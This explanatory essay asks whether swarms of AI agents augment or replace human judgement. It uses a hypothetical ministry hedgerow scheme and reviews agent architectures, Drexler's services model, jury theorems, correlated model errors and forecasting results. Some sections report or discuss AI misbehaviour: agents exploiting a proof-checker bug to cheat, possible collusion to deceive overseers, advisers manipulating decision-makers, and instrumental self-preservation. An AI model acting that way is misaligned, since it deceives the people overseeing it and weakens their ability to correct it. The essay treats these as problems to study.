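# Can Swarms of AI Agents Augment Human Judgement Rather Than Replace It?

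## What is an agent swarm, and what would it mean for one to augment human judgement?

An agent swarm is a system of many AI agents that work together on shared or related tasks. Each agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) that has tools and a goal, and takes a series of actions without a person directing each one. Several companies now offer swarms, mostly for programming and research. Swarms vary enormously in size. A British ministry built one from four agents in 2025, and *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) describes roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a mathematical problem.

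Some researchers hope that such groups, with people among them, would serve human judgement better than one powerful general-purpose agent. That hope combines two separate questions, whether a swarm performs well and whether people still do the judging. A swarm could write excellent policy advice for a ministry where nobody exercises judgement any more, or it could leave the officials in charge but waste their time.

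### How a swarm handles one request

*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into two parts, the language model and a "harness" of ordinary code around it. The harness sends the model a text containing the goal, the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a next step, such as a web search or a calculation. The harness runs that step, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit. When the record grows too long for the model to take in, the harness has to cut or compress it, and the agent can lose track of its original goal.

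Suppose an official in a farming ministry has to advise a minister on a proposal to pay farmers for restoring hedgerows. The official asks an orchestrator to analyse the proposal and recommend whether to adopt it. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. This one asks one specialist agent what the scheme would cost, another what happened to birds and insects under earlier schemes, and a third which passages of the draft are too vague to administer. "Specialist" can mean less here than it would among people, because the agents may all run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions and tools.

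The specialists work at the same time, and each sends back a short report rather than everything it has read. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this compression loses information. The orchestrator may find that the cost estimate relies on an unchecked count of farms, and ask for another round. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on a visual tool for diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, lists this monitoring as one of an orchestrator's jobs, along with deciding whether to continue, change strategy or stop. A reviewing agent then checks the draft's claims against the specialists' reports and returns any it cannot trace to them. The analysis then goes to the official, who approves it or sends it back.

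The UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) tried a smaller version in January and February 2025. Defra's *Agent swarms* describes an orchestrator and three specialist agents that read farming policy documents. One specialist criticised clarity, structure and tone, another looked for missing information, and the third flagged vague language and unclear requirements. The orchestrator picked the next agent based on the discussion so far, and every agent could see the whole conversation. A person could approve the analysis or return it for more work, and a cap on tool calls kept the agents from running indefinitely. The team hypothesised that a swarm like this would produce better analysis than a single agent, but the trial did not settle this because Defra had not yet worked out how to measure the quality of the analysis.

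An orchestrator can work from written instructions, or it can learn the job through training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) identifies Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the clearest public case of training. Moonshot rewarded Kimi's orchestrator for good results, running work in parallel and getting subtasks finished. The company reports that a later version can direct up to 300 agents through 4,000 coordinated steps. Such training affects human judgement as well as speed, because the way an orchestrator divides a request determines which questions anyone asks about the hedgerows. A trained orchestrator learns how to divide requests from rewards that the official never sees.

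### Who talks to whom

The hedgerow swarm has an agent in charge, but other swarms don't. Kim and colleagues sort the designs in the most useful way, by which agents exchange messages with each other.

In an ensemble, several models or agents answer the same question separately, and a further step combines their answers. For example, five agents would each write a complete hedgerow analysis without seeing the others' work, and a vote would pick the recommendation. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), a study of how to match models to roles in agent teams, runs three agents this way and combines their outputs by a fixed rule that doesn't use a language model. Kim and colleagues define the final step differently. In their "independent" version, it only joins the answers together, without voting on or comparing them, so a poor result for that design is weak evidence against voting.

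The hedgerow example uses an orchestrated team. In its simplest form, the orchestrator exchanges messages with each specialist, and the specialists do not communicate with one another. *InconLens* describes centralised systems of this kind as among the most widely used in practice. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of medical agents, gives one reason to prefer them, which is that a central controller provides clear points at which a person can intervene. The controller is also a single point of failure, because if it misinterprets the official's request, every specialist works on the wrong question.

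A decentralised swarm has no orchestrator, and its agents coordinate as peers. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* tests a form in which three agents first analyse the task alone, then each reconsiders after seeing the others' outputs, and a mechanical vote decides the answer. Kim and colleagues let every agent address every other over several rounds of debate. A swarm of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 agents have 3 possible conversations and 100 agents have 4,950, whereas 100 specialists under one orchestrator have only 100. An official checking how such a swarm reached its view of hedgerows could therefore have a great deal to read. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* warns that looser coordination, though flexible, may be less reliable where safety is at stake.

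Real systems often blend these designs. *Swarm (/swarm)*, a page in Google's documentation for its programming tool Antigravity, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while another component checks their work. Zhang finds six recurring patterns in the literature and notes that production systems typically combine two or three.

Most of this activity is division of labour rather than pooling of judgements. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) reports that information systems studies of several language models mostly concern delegation and coordination. Few concern combining independent estimates to make a group more accurate, which the paper describes as the core mechanism of swarm intelligence. So a "swarm" completing a large task may have little bearing on whether many agents judge better than one.

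The word "swarm" came from the study of insects, birds and robots. A classical swarm consists of many simple units that follow a few local rules, with no leader and no view of the whole. The term "swarm intelligence" dates from work on robotic systems in 1989 and now also covers groups of people linked by software. Most language-model swarms fit the classical definition poorly, because their members are complicated and many have a leader. Osmani (2026) reports in *Claude Code Swarms* that developers began calling coordinated teams of specialised agents "swarms", and the product discussed there has a lead agent that delegates. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, rebuilt a classic flocking simulation with language-model prompts in place of the rules. Their version took 1,054 seconds, compared with 3.5 for the original, and they consider it decentralised but far from scalable.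 Findings about the strength of leaderless groups of ants therefore do not automatically apply to language-model swarms.

### Augmentation or replacement

Augmentation is an arrangement in which people still make the judgement that counts, and make it better with AI than without. Replacement is an arrangement in which the AI system in effect makes the judgement, whether or not a person formally approves it. Four tests help to tell which of the two a given swarm has produced:

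1. Who chooses the goal and makes the final decision?
2. Do people with the swarm do better than people alone, and better than the swarm alone?
3. Can people notice the swarm's errors and reverse them?
4. Do people keep the skill to do so?

The test of who decides is harder to pass than it looks, because executing a task involves decisions of its own. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes teams in which people set the strategy and Claude, the company's model, executes the work. But the instruction "Recommend whether to adopt it" could mean judging by cost to the taxpayer, benefit to birds or fairness among farmers. If the official does not specify which, the orchestrator will choose, possibly without mentioning that there was a choice.

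Officials using a swarm can do better than officials working alone but worse than the swarm alone. Suppose that, out of 100 proposals, officials alone reach the right verdict on 70, the swarm alone on 85, and officials using the swarm on 80. The swarm has augmented the officials' judgement, but the arrangement looks unstable, because a ministry that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to remove the officials and gain five correct verdicts. If officials using the swarm scored 90, the result would be complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either does alone. In policy, as Defra's missing benchmark illustrates, there is often no agreed list of right answers to score against, and part of the disagreement is about values. In those cases, judging whether a swarm augments human judgement has to depend less on comparing results and more on who decides.

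Noticing and reversing errors depends on human oversight, meaning a person's practical ability to understand what a system is doing, notice errors, and correct or stop it. An approval button lets a person stop the system but doesn't help them understand it, and understanding may be the scarcer part. Zhang reports a warning from Anthropic that sub-agents, which work under a lead agent, make it harder for users to understand and steer work in progress. Among the 84 works that the survey retained, Zhang found none that made steerability by users an explicit goal of training. Adding more agents presumably makes oversight harder, and Davenport guesses that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. Timing also matters, because the official can correct a hedgerow analysis far more easily before the minister announces the scheme than after the first payments have gone out.

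The skill test takes longer to apply than the others. An arrangement might do well on everything else in its first year, while officials still remember how to read an ecological study or take apart a cost estimate, but do badly in its fifth. New staff are a particular worry because they may never have done the work unaided. Whether skill decays this way needs to be measured, but a two-month trial like Defra's could hardly detect it.

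After a year with the swarm, the official receives two analyses a day, each with a recommendation and a short summary, and has approved every one so far. The hedgerow analysis recommends adoption and contains no false statement. But the orchestrator never asked any specialist about tenant farmers, some of whom may need a landlord's consent before they plant anything. The reviewing agent missed this omission because it compares claims with reports, and the analysis made no claim about tenants. The official has twenty minutes, reads the summary and approves the recommendation.

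Formally, an official made this decision and is accountable for the swarm's output, as Defra advises. But the arrangement does badly on each of the four tests. The orchestrator chose what would count as a good scheme. An official who approves everything makes the same decisions the swarm would have made alone, so the two together cannot do better than the swarm. The gap about tenants went uncorrected. And a year of reading summaries may have weakened the knowledge of farming that would once have made the official think of tenants.

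An official who approves every one of the swarm's analyses may still be exercising judgement, having checked each one carefully and found it sound. One way to test this would be to add a few analyses with known faults to the daily pile, including one that supports the opposite conclusion just as neatly. If the official approves those too, the swarm has been making the decisions.

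## Why would many agents be better for people than one general-purpose agent?

The fullest argument for many agents, which is more about control than accuracy, is that people could direct and check a collection of limited systems more easily than one system that did everything. Drexler (2019) made this argument at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, before companies sold the kind of swarm described above. At the time, writers on advanced AI often pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual task, as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its goals across the world. Drexler thought this picture borrowed too much from the human mind.

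### General ability as a collection of services

Drexler's alternative is a collection of services that each do a particular task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, and then stop. The collection is general because it includes services that build new ones. If the farming official asked how much carbon the hedgerows would store, and no existing service could estimate it, a development service would build and test one that could. Drexler argues that such a collection could exceed human ability at every task without containing a general agent.

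Language translation is an early example in the report. A superb translation system would need to know about law, sport, chemistry and human motives, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Training it harder to translate well and efficiently would not give it broader goals, because computation spent on anything else would be wasted.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes a process in which people choose among plans proposed by competing AI systems, with advice from other systems that look for problems. Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan in pieces, each with a fixed budget and fixed authority, while monitors report the results so that people can revise the plan. The essay compares this to how human organisations get spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands the whole project.

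### Intelligence as a social product

A second argument is historical. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all work with a Google research team, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Among primates it increased with group size, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and law let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. They expect AI to continue this sequence in mixed groups of people and machines. One person might direct many agents, one AI system might serve many people, or many of each might work together in changing combinations.

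Evans and colleagues also propose a different approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The dominant method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The researchers liken this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They would instead rely on institutions that give agents well-defined roles, like "judge", "attorney" and "jury", which allow a courtroom to function no matter who fills them.

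Some of their evidence comes from single models. They report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produce something like a debate among several perspectives, and that this explains the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewarded only accuracy made the debate more pronounced. This supports the idea that good reasoning draws on several perspectives, but it weakens the case for using several agents, since one model can apparently supply them itself.

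The history also suggests a problem for human judgement. Evans and colleagues mention a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and they consider the system more intelligent than the scribe. An official could likewise become part of an intelligent system whose conclusions they cannot judge.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious proposal in *Holos*, a platform for millions of agents that they have built and opened to the public. Their software creates agent profiles by combining a role, a qualifier and a task, such as a privacy-focused senior analyst who visualises financial reports. The profiles stay inactive in a database until a task arrives. An engine then gives the chosen agent a language model and a set of tools, and a market-driven orchestrator coordinates the work.

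Nie and colleagues argue that no single model could be good at everything, because its design and training data always bias it. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning algorithm outperforms all others when performance is averaged over all possible tasks. But the theorem gives swarms no advantage, because a swarm with a fixed way of combining its members' work is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. The average also includes an enormous number of tasks that have no pattern to learn and that nobody needs done.

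Together, these proposals contain four claims: that narrow roles limit what any one agent can do, that agents can check one another, that visible disagreement gives people something to judge, and that having many agents spreads power. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

### Narrow roles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that capable agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Drexler recalls an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that this reasoning applies only to goals without limits of scope or time. An agent that has to estimate the cost of a hedgerow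 scheme by Friday, on a fixed budget, gains nothing from continuing to exist after the deadline.

Developers can also limit a model from outside, even if they do not understand how it works internally. They can restrict the information it receives, reset its memory between tasks and cap its computation. For example, a cost specialist agent that can only read farm records cannot write to farmers, even if it is capable of persuading them.

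These limits have to be real, because the hedgerow specialists could be the same general model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes specialisation in today's AI groups as often superficial. This is consistent with Drexler's view, which allows a narrow task to draw on broad knowledge, but it means that the agent's permissions and budget are what restrain it. If those fail, the agent has a general model's full range of abilities.

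A more demanding condition is that the swarm as a whole stays limited, as well as each agent in it. Suppose the ministry gives an orchestrator the goal of getting as many farmers as possible to join the hedgerow scheme. The orchestrator has one agent list the farmers who have not applied, another write to them, and a third work out which letters succeeded, then repeats the three tasks. Each task finishes on time and within budget, but together the narrow agents act as a general-purpose agent with an open-ended goal.

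Genewein and colleagues treat this kind of coordination as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They draw on philosophical work about group agents, such as corporations, which may have aims and beliefs distinct from those of their members. Fully automated companies might become group agents too. Some could emerge from markets in AI services without anyone designing them, and here the report cites Drexler's own model. AI groups could also be more unified than human ones, because their members might all be copies of one model and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

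Drexler argues that it is circular to claim a network of services would turn itself into a single agent, because only something that was already an agent would take steps to do so. He adds that the network could accumulate resources and improve its technology without having a will, as an economy tends to do.

I find no gap in that logic, but it does little about a company that deliberately gives its orchestrator an open-ended goal.

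Drexler concedes in his report that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and that someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. The whole aim of Nie and colleagues is for general intelligence to emerge from the group.

### Agents that check one another

Engineers already ask for rival proposals, send designs to independent reviewers and pay teams to attack those designs. Separate agents could fill all these roles cheaply. The obvious worry is that the agents would collude to deceive people instead of checking one another.

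Drexler answers that agents can collude more easily when they are few and similar, meet repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can carry out the deception even if some refuse to join. Designers can reverse all these conditions. They can use many agents with different training and opposed tasks, erase their memories between cases, and show each only what its own task requires. A single critic that reports the deception can then spoil it. Defra's trial swarm was closer to the conditions that make collusion easy, since it had four agents that could all see the whole conversation. Nobody has suggested that they colluded against the ministry, but the design would have done little to stop them.

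Agents can also fail together without colluding. If five reviewers each miss a given fault one time in five, and their misses are unrelated, all five will miss it about 3 times in 10,000. If the reviewers are copies that overlook the same things, all five will miss it one time in five. Agents that tend to make mistakes on the same cases have correlated errors, and Drexler's precautions reduce these only to the extent that the precautions make the agents see and reason differently.

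Agents began to check one another, but with limited success, in a case study by Paglieri and colleagues that Genewein and colleagues describe. The agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Without being told to, some agents pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. But they had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters. The researchers think the group could have contained the cheating if it had been able to do these things.

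That is encouraging for Evans and colleagues, who want to build such powers into agents' roles. But Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, cautions that the new protocols that let agents exchange messages do not settle what agents should communicate or how to make their interactions reliable. Sifakis also argues that trustworthy agency requires not only correct behaviour but also an ability to take account of the norms that apply, and somebody who is accountable for the results. A human judge who takes bribes can lose the job and go to prison. It is unclear what the equivalent penalty would be for an agent acting as a judge, unless it falls on whoever deployed the agent.

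### Disagreement that people can see

An adviser who wants a particular result has a reason to manipulate the person taking the advice. Suppose one version of the hedgerow scheme would produce 10 units of public benefit if the minister adopted it, and another would produce 8. The minister has a 50% chance of accepting the better version and a 90% chance of accepting the other, which sounds more attractive. An AI system trained to produce the best expected result would compare 0.5 × 10 = 5 with 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and recommend the worse version. It could raise the expected result further by exaggerating that version's merits. Drexler proposes a way to remove this reason to manipulate from AI advisers.

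Drexler would train the system to maximise the benefit on the assumption that the minister accepts. The comparison would then be 10 against 8, however likely the minister was to accept, so training would not reward persuasion. The system would also offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, leaving out any that another option beats on every count. The minister would still make the value judgement between a cheap scheme and one that protects more birds. Drexler admits that competition could spoil this, because developers who depend on demand for their advice have a reason to make it appealing.

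The disagreement helps only if it reflects a real doubt and the orchestrator includes it in the summary. Two agents told to argue opposite sides will disagree about anything. The options must also cover what matters. If none of the five options mentions tenant farmers, having five is no better than having one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may omit the drawback people would have cared about, and adds that people check a system less as they come to trust it more.

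Gwern's main objection is that competition will remove people from decisions. Gwern argues against "tool AI", which only supplies information and leaves every action to a person. The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how much one slow step limits the speed of a whole process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

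The same arithmetic applies to the ministry. Suppose an analysis takes nine hours and the official's judgement takes one. A swarm that does the analysis a hundred times faster cuts the total from 10 hours to about 1.1. The official now accounts for 92% of that time, and this share grows as the swarm gets faster, so the official looks more and more like the problem.

One precedent is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

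Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what data to collect and how long to think will learn more than one that cannot. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool. More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, argues that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

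The swarms now on sale consist of agents, which supports this prediction. But the prediction is a weaker objection to Drexler's services model than to a defence of pure tools, because the services model includes agents with limited tasks. An agent that decides for itself which farm records to read is still only estimating a cost, but the objection is more serious at the step where a person is supposed to choose.

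Drexler replies that speed matters much less in strategy. Missile defence and financial trading may force people to hand over control, but a strategy unfolds over months or years, and a system that can make excellent decisions can offer people excellent options instead. Senior people will also want to keep their authority. This is persuasive for the hedgerow scheme, where an hour of an official's time is trivial beside years of planting. It is less so for an office with thousands of small, non-urgent decisions, where the hours add up. Drexler suggests that when time is short, a decision-maker could scan the options and make a quick gut choice. A person would still be formally in charge, but this would be hard to tell from replacement.

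### Spreading power

The hope that many agents would spread power comes mainly from Evans and colleagues. They want governments to run AI systems with explicit values, such as equity and due process, as a check on companies and on other parts of government. A labour department's system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. A court's system might check whether an executive agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They fear that without such systems, a financial regulator would rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to oversee AI-assisted traders.

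Many agents are better for people than one only if they answer to different people who can act on what the agents find. Large numbers alone are not enough. Holos can hold millions of agents, but one engine stores them, starts them and derives them all from the same basic template. A company that acquires a million agents becomes more powerful, and may find them easier to control than a human workforce. Genewein and colleagues note that human organisations need many layers of management partly because people communicate slowly, a constraint that copies of one model would largely escape.

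Separate owners may not be enough either. If the labour department and the company it audits both rent the same model, the model's developer has influence over both sides. The number of developers could stay small because, according to Sifakis, the pursuit of ever-larger models creates a "compute divide" that only the wealthiest can cross.

Evans and colleagues could fairly answer that they never relied on the number of agents, because they ask for separate institutions with the authority to check one another. But legislators would then have to fund the auditors and give them access to company systems. Swarms would also be optional, since a regulator with one general-purpose agent could audit a company that uses another, and power would be just as divided.

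### What reasoning can settle

We can establish some of this by reasoning alone. If limited systems can do each task people need, including building further systems, then a collection of them can do all those tasks, so very capable AI does not have to be one agent with open-ended goals. Developers can also train AI advisers on an objective that does not reward persuasion. However, by the same kind of reasoning, limited tasks can add up to an unlimited project, and a million agents can have one owner. We cannot tell from these arguments which systems companies will choose to build.

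Researchers still need to measure how often reviewing agents miss the same faults, and whether officials decide better when they see agents disagree than when they see a single recommendation. Only experience will show whether ministries keep paying for the official's time once the swarm does well without it.

Many of the protections would also work with a single agent. A ministry could restrict one general-purpose agent's permissions, give it a deadline, clear its memory after each task and require it to present three options. But it could not get a second opinion from that agent that was likely to contain different mistakes. The case for many agents therefore depends heavily on how much their mistakes differ.

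## When do many judgements combine into a better one, and do AI agents meet the conditions?

Simple mathematics shows how much a group gains when its members make different mistakes. The oldest result dates from 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the conditions under which a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter.

### Nine agents and a vote

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*, and the voters are independent, so learning that one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the others. If *p* is more than one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority decision, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. (The group should have an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

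Suppose nine agents each judge whether the hedgerow scheme will stay within its budget, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time, because it needs only five of the nine to be right.

The theorem also implies that when each agent is right less than half the time, adding agents makes the majority less likely to be right. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a group of nine is right 27% of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 about 2% of the time. The official cannot tell from the vote whether the agents are right more or less than half the time, because a wrong answer can win by as large a majority as a right one.

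Agents that are right on average can still be wrong more than half the time on particular questions. Suppose three-quarters of budget questions are ordinary, and each agent gets these right 90% of the time. The rest contain a trap, such as an out-of-date count of farms, and each agent gets these right only 10% of the time. Each agent is then right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of nine agents is right on only about 75% of questions, compared with 90% if each agent had a 70% chance of being right on every question. A thousand agents would do no better, because the majority would nearly always be wrong on the questions with a trap.

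The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether the scheme will stay within budget. There may be no right answer to whether it is fair to pay large farms more than small ones, and if the agents voted nine to nothing on that, the official would mostly learn what the models' developers had trained them to favour.

### How correlation limits a crowd

Many judgements are numbers rather than votes. Suppose *n* agents estimate the scheme's cost. Each agent's error has variance σ² (the average squared distance from its mean), and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average estimate contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by *n*²:

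variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Adding agents shrinks the second term but leaves the first alone. Independent agents would have a variance of σ²/*n*, so we can ask how many independent agents would do as well as the correlated ones:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, 100 agents are equivalent to 100/50.5, or about two, independent judges. Even a million agents would be equivalent to about two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Using two independent judges instead of one still cuts the typical error by about 30%. But five agents are already equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, so the ministry would gain little from the other 95.

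The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every agent underestimates the cost of every scheme by a fifth, their average will too, however weakly their other errors are correlated.

### What diversity adds

The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised, describes the same trade-off for a single question:

squared error of the crowd = average squared error of its members − variance of their predictions

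Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, trace this identity to a 1994 paper on neural networks. The identity holds for any set of numbers. Suppose three agents estimate the hedgerow scheme's cost at £6 million, £12 million and £18 million, and the true cost is £15 million. The squared errors are 81, 9 and 9, which average 33. The estimates average 12, and their squared distances from that average are 36, 0 and 36, which average 24. The identity gives the crowd a squared error of 33 − 24 = 9, which is correct because 12 misses 15 by 3, and 3 squared is 9.

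The theorem guarantees that the crowd does at least as well as its average member, but not that it beats its best member. Here two of the three agents were as close as the crowd. More diversity improves a crowd only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the average squared error. If the lowest estimate were £0 instead of £6 million, the variance would rise from 24 to 56, but the average squared error would rise from 33 to 81, so the crowd's squared error would rise from 9 to 25.

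### How alike are language models' mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Good models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

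Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that continues, as models improve, the accuracy of their combined judgements will fall further short of what their individual accuracy would suggest.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more refined measure. The measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups, and harder questions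 explained little of this.

This matters for agents that review one another's work. Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The hedgerow swarm's reviewing agent would presumably be most lenient towards errors it would have made itself.

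In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72%, compared with about 68% for its average member and 71.8% for its best.

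People share errors too, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4 and 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar tasks. The estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable.

For an official, Kohli's most useful result may be that when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong in about one in 5,000 such cases, so unanimous agreement in a swarm is much weaker evidence than it looks.

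Voting can even discard correct answers that some members of the group gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the correct answer. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since there were 15 models and only a short list of options. But when models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the correct answer was often in the minority. A lawyer who could recognise it would improve a great deal on the vote.

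The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to crowds, because a user often learns which model was best only after seeing the right answers. A ministry that has to choose in advance may do better with a vote than with an average model from the panel. But it could also test the models on past cases and use the most accurate one, which would be cheaper than running all 15 each time.

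The trap example above seems close to what happens in practice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Across questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. On any one question, though, the answers scattered almost independently around that question's average error. So the correlation arose because some questions led all the models to err in the same direction, not because the models copied each other's random slips. By the formula, 30 answers from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones, and 30 from the same model only 1.1. The second figure is more relevant to a swarm whose agents all run on the same model, although larger models might differ.

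When questions have no single right answer, researchers can instead measure how similar the responses are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the responses to lists of numbers that represent meaning, then scored the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means identical. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, models repeatedly described it as a river.

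In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with responses to unrelated requests, which have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that expressed different ideas about the same request, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The river metaphor also appeared in 80.5% of responses from a newer set of models. People are fond of that metaphor too, though, and nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison.

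The objection does not apply to the studies of multiple-choice errors, which compare models against a known chance rate. But we know less about how much variety a swarm would give a ministry that wants five different hedgerow schemes to choose from.

### AI forecasters against human forecasters

Forecasting is a good test of pooled judgement because events eventually supply the right answer. In an influential early experiment, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave a varied group of language models questions from a real forecasting tournament, with no way to look up news, and compared the group's median forecasts with those of the human entrants. Twelve models did about as well as 925 people, according to the summary in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). But the test had only 31 questions (*Can LLMs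 Predict the Future?*, 2026), so it could easily have missed a real difference.

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters rather than an ordinary crowd. The forecasting platform Metaculus holds tournaments in which a team of AI bots and a team of ten professionals answer the same questions. It combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and gives the bots a negative score if they do worse than the professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the top ten bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Neither 2026 score is statistically distinguishable from a tie.

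A second benchmark gives similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The top system, from the company Cassi, uses an ensemble of models, then has another model analyse their reasoning and produce the final forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The institute adjusts for this statistically but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots forecast at the same time.

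The best AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best human ones on ordinary questions about future events. But ministries usually need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to farmland birds if they adopted the hedgerow scheme and if they did not. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are also harder to score, because nobody will see the outcome of the option the ministry doesn't choose.

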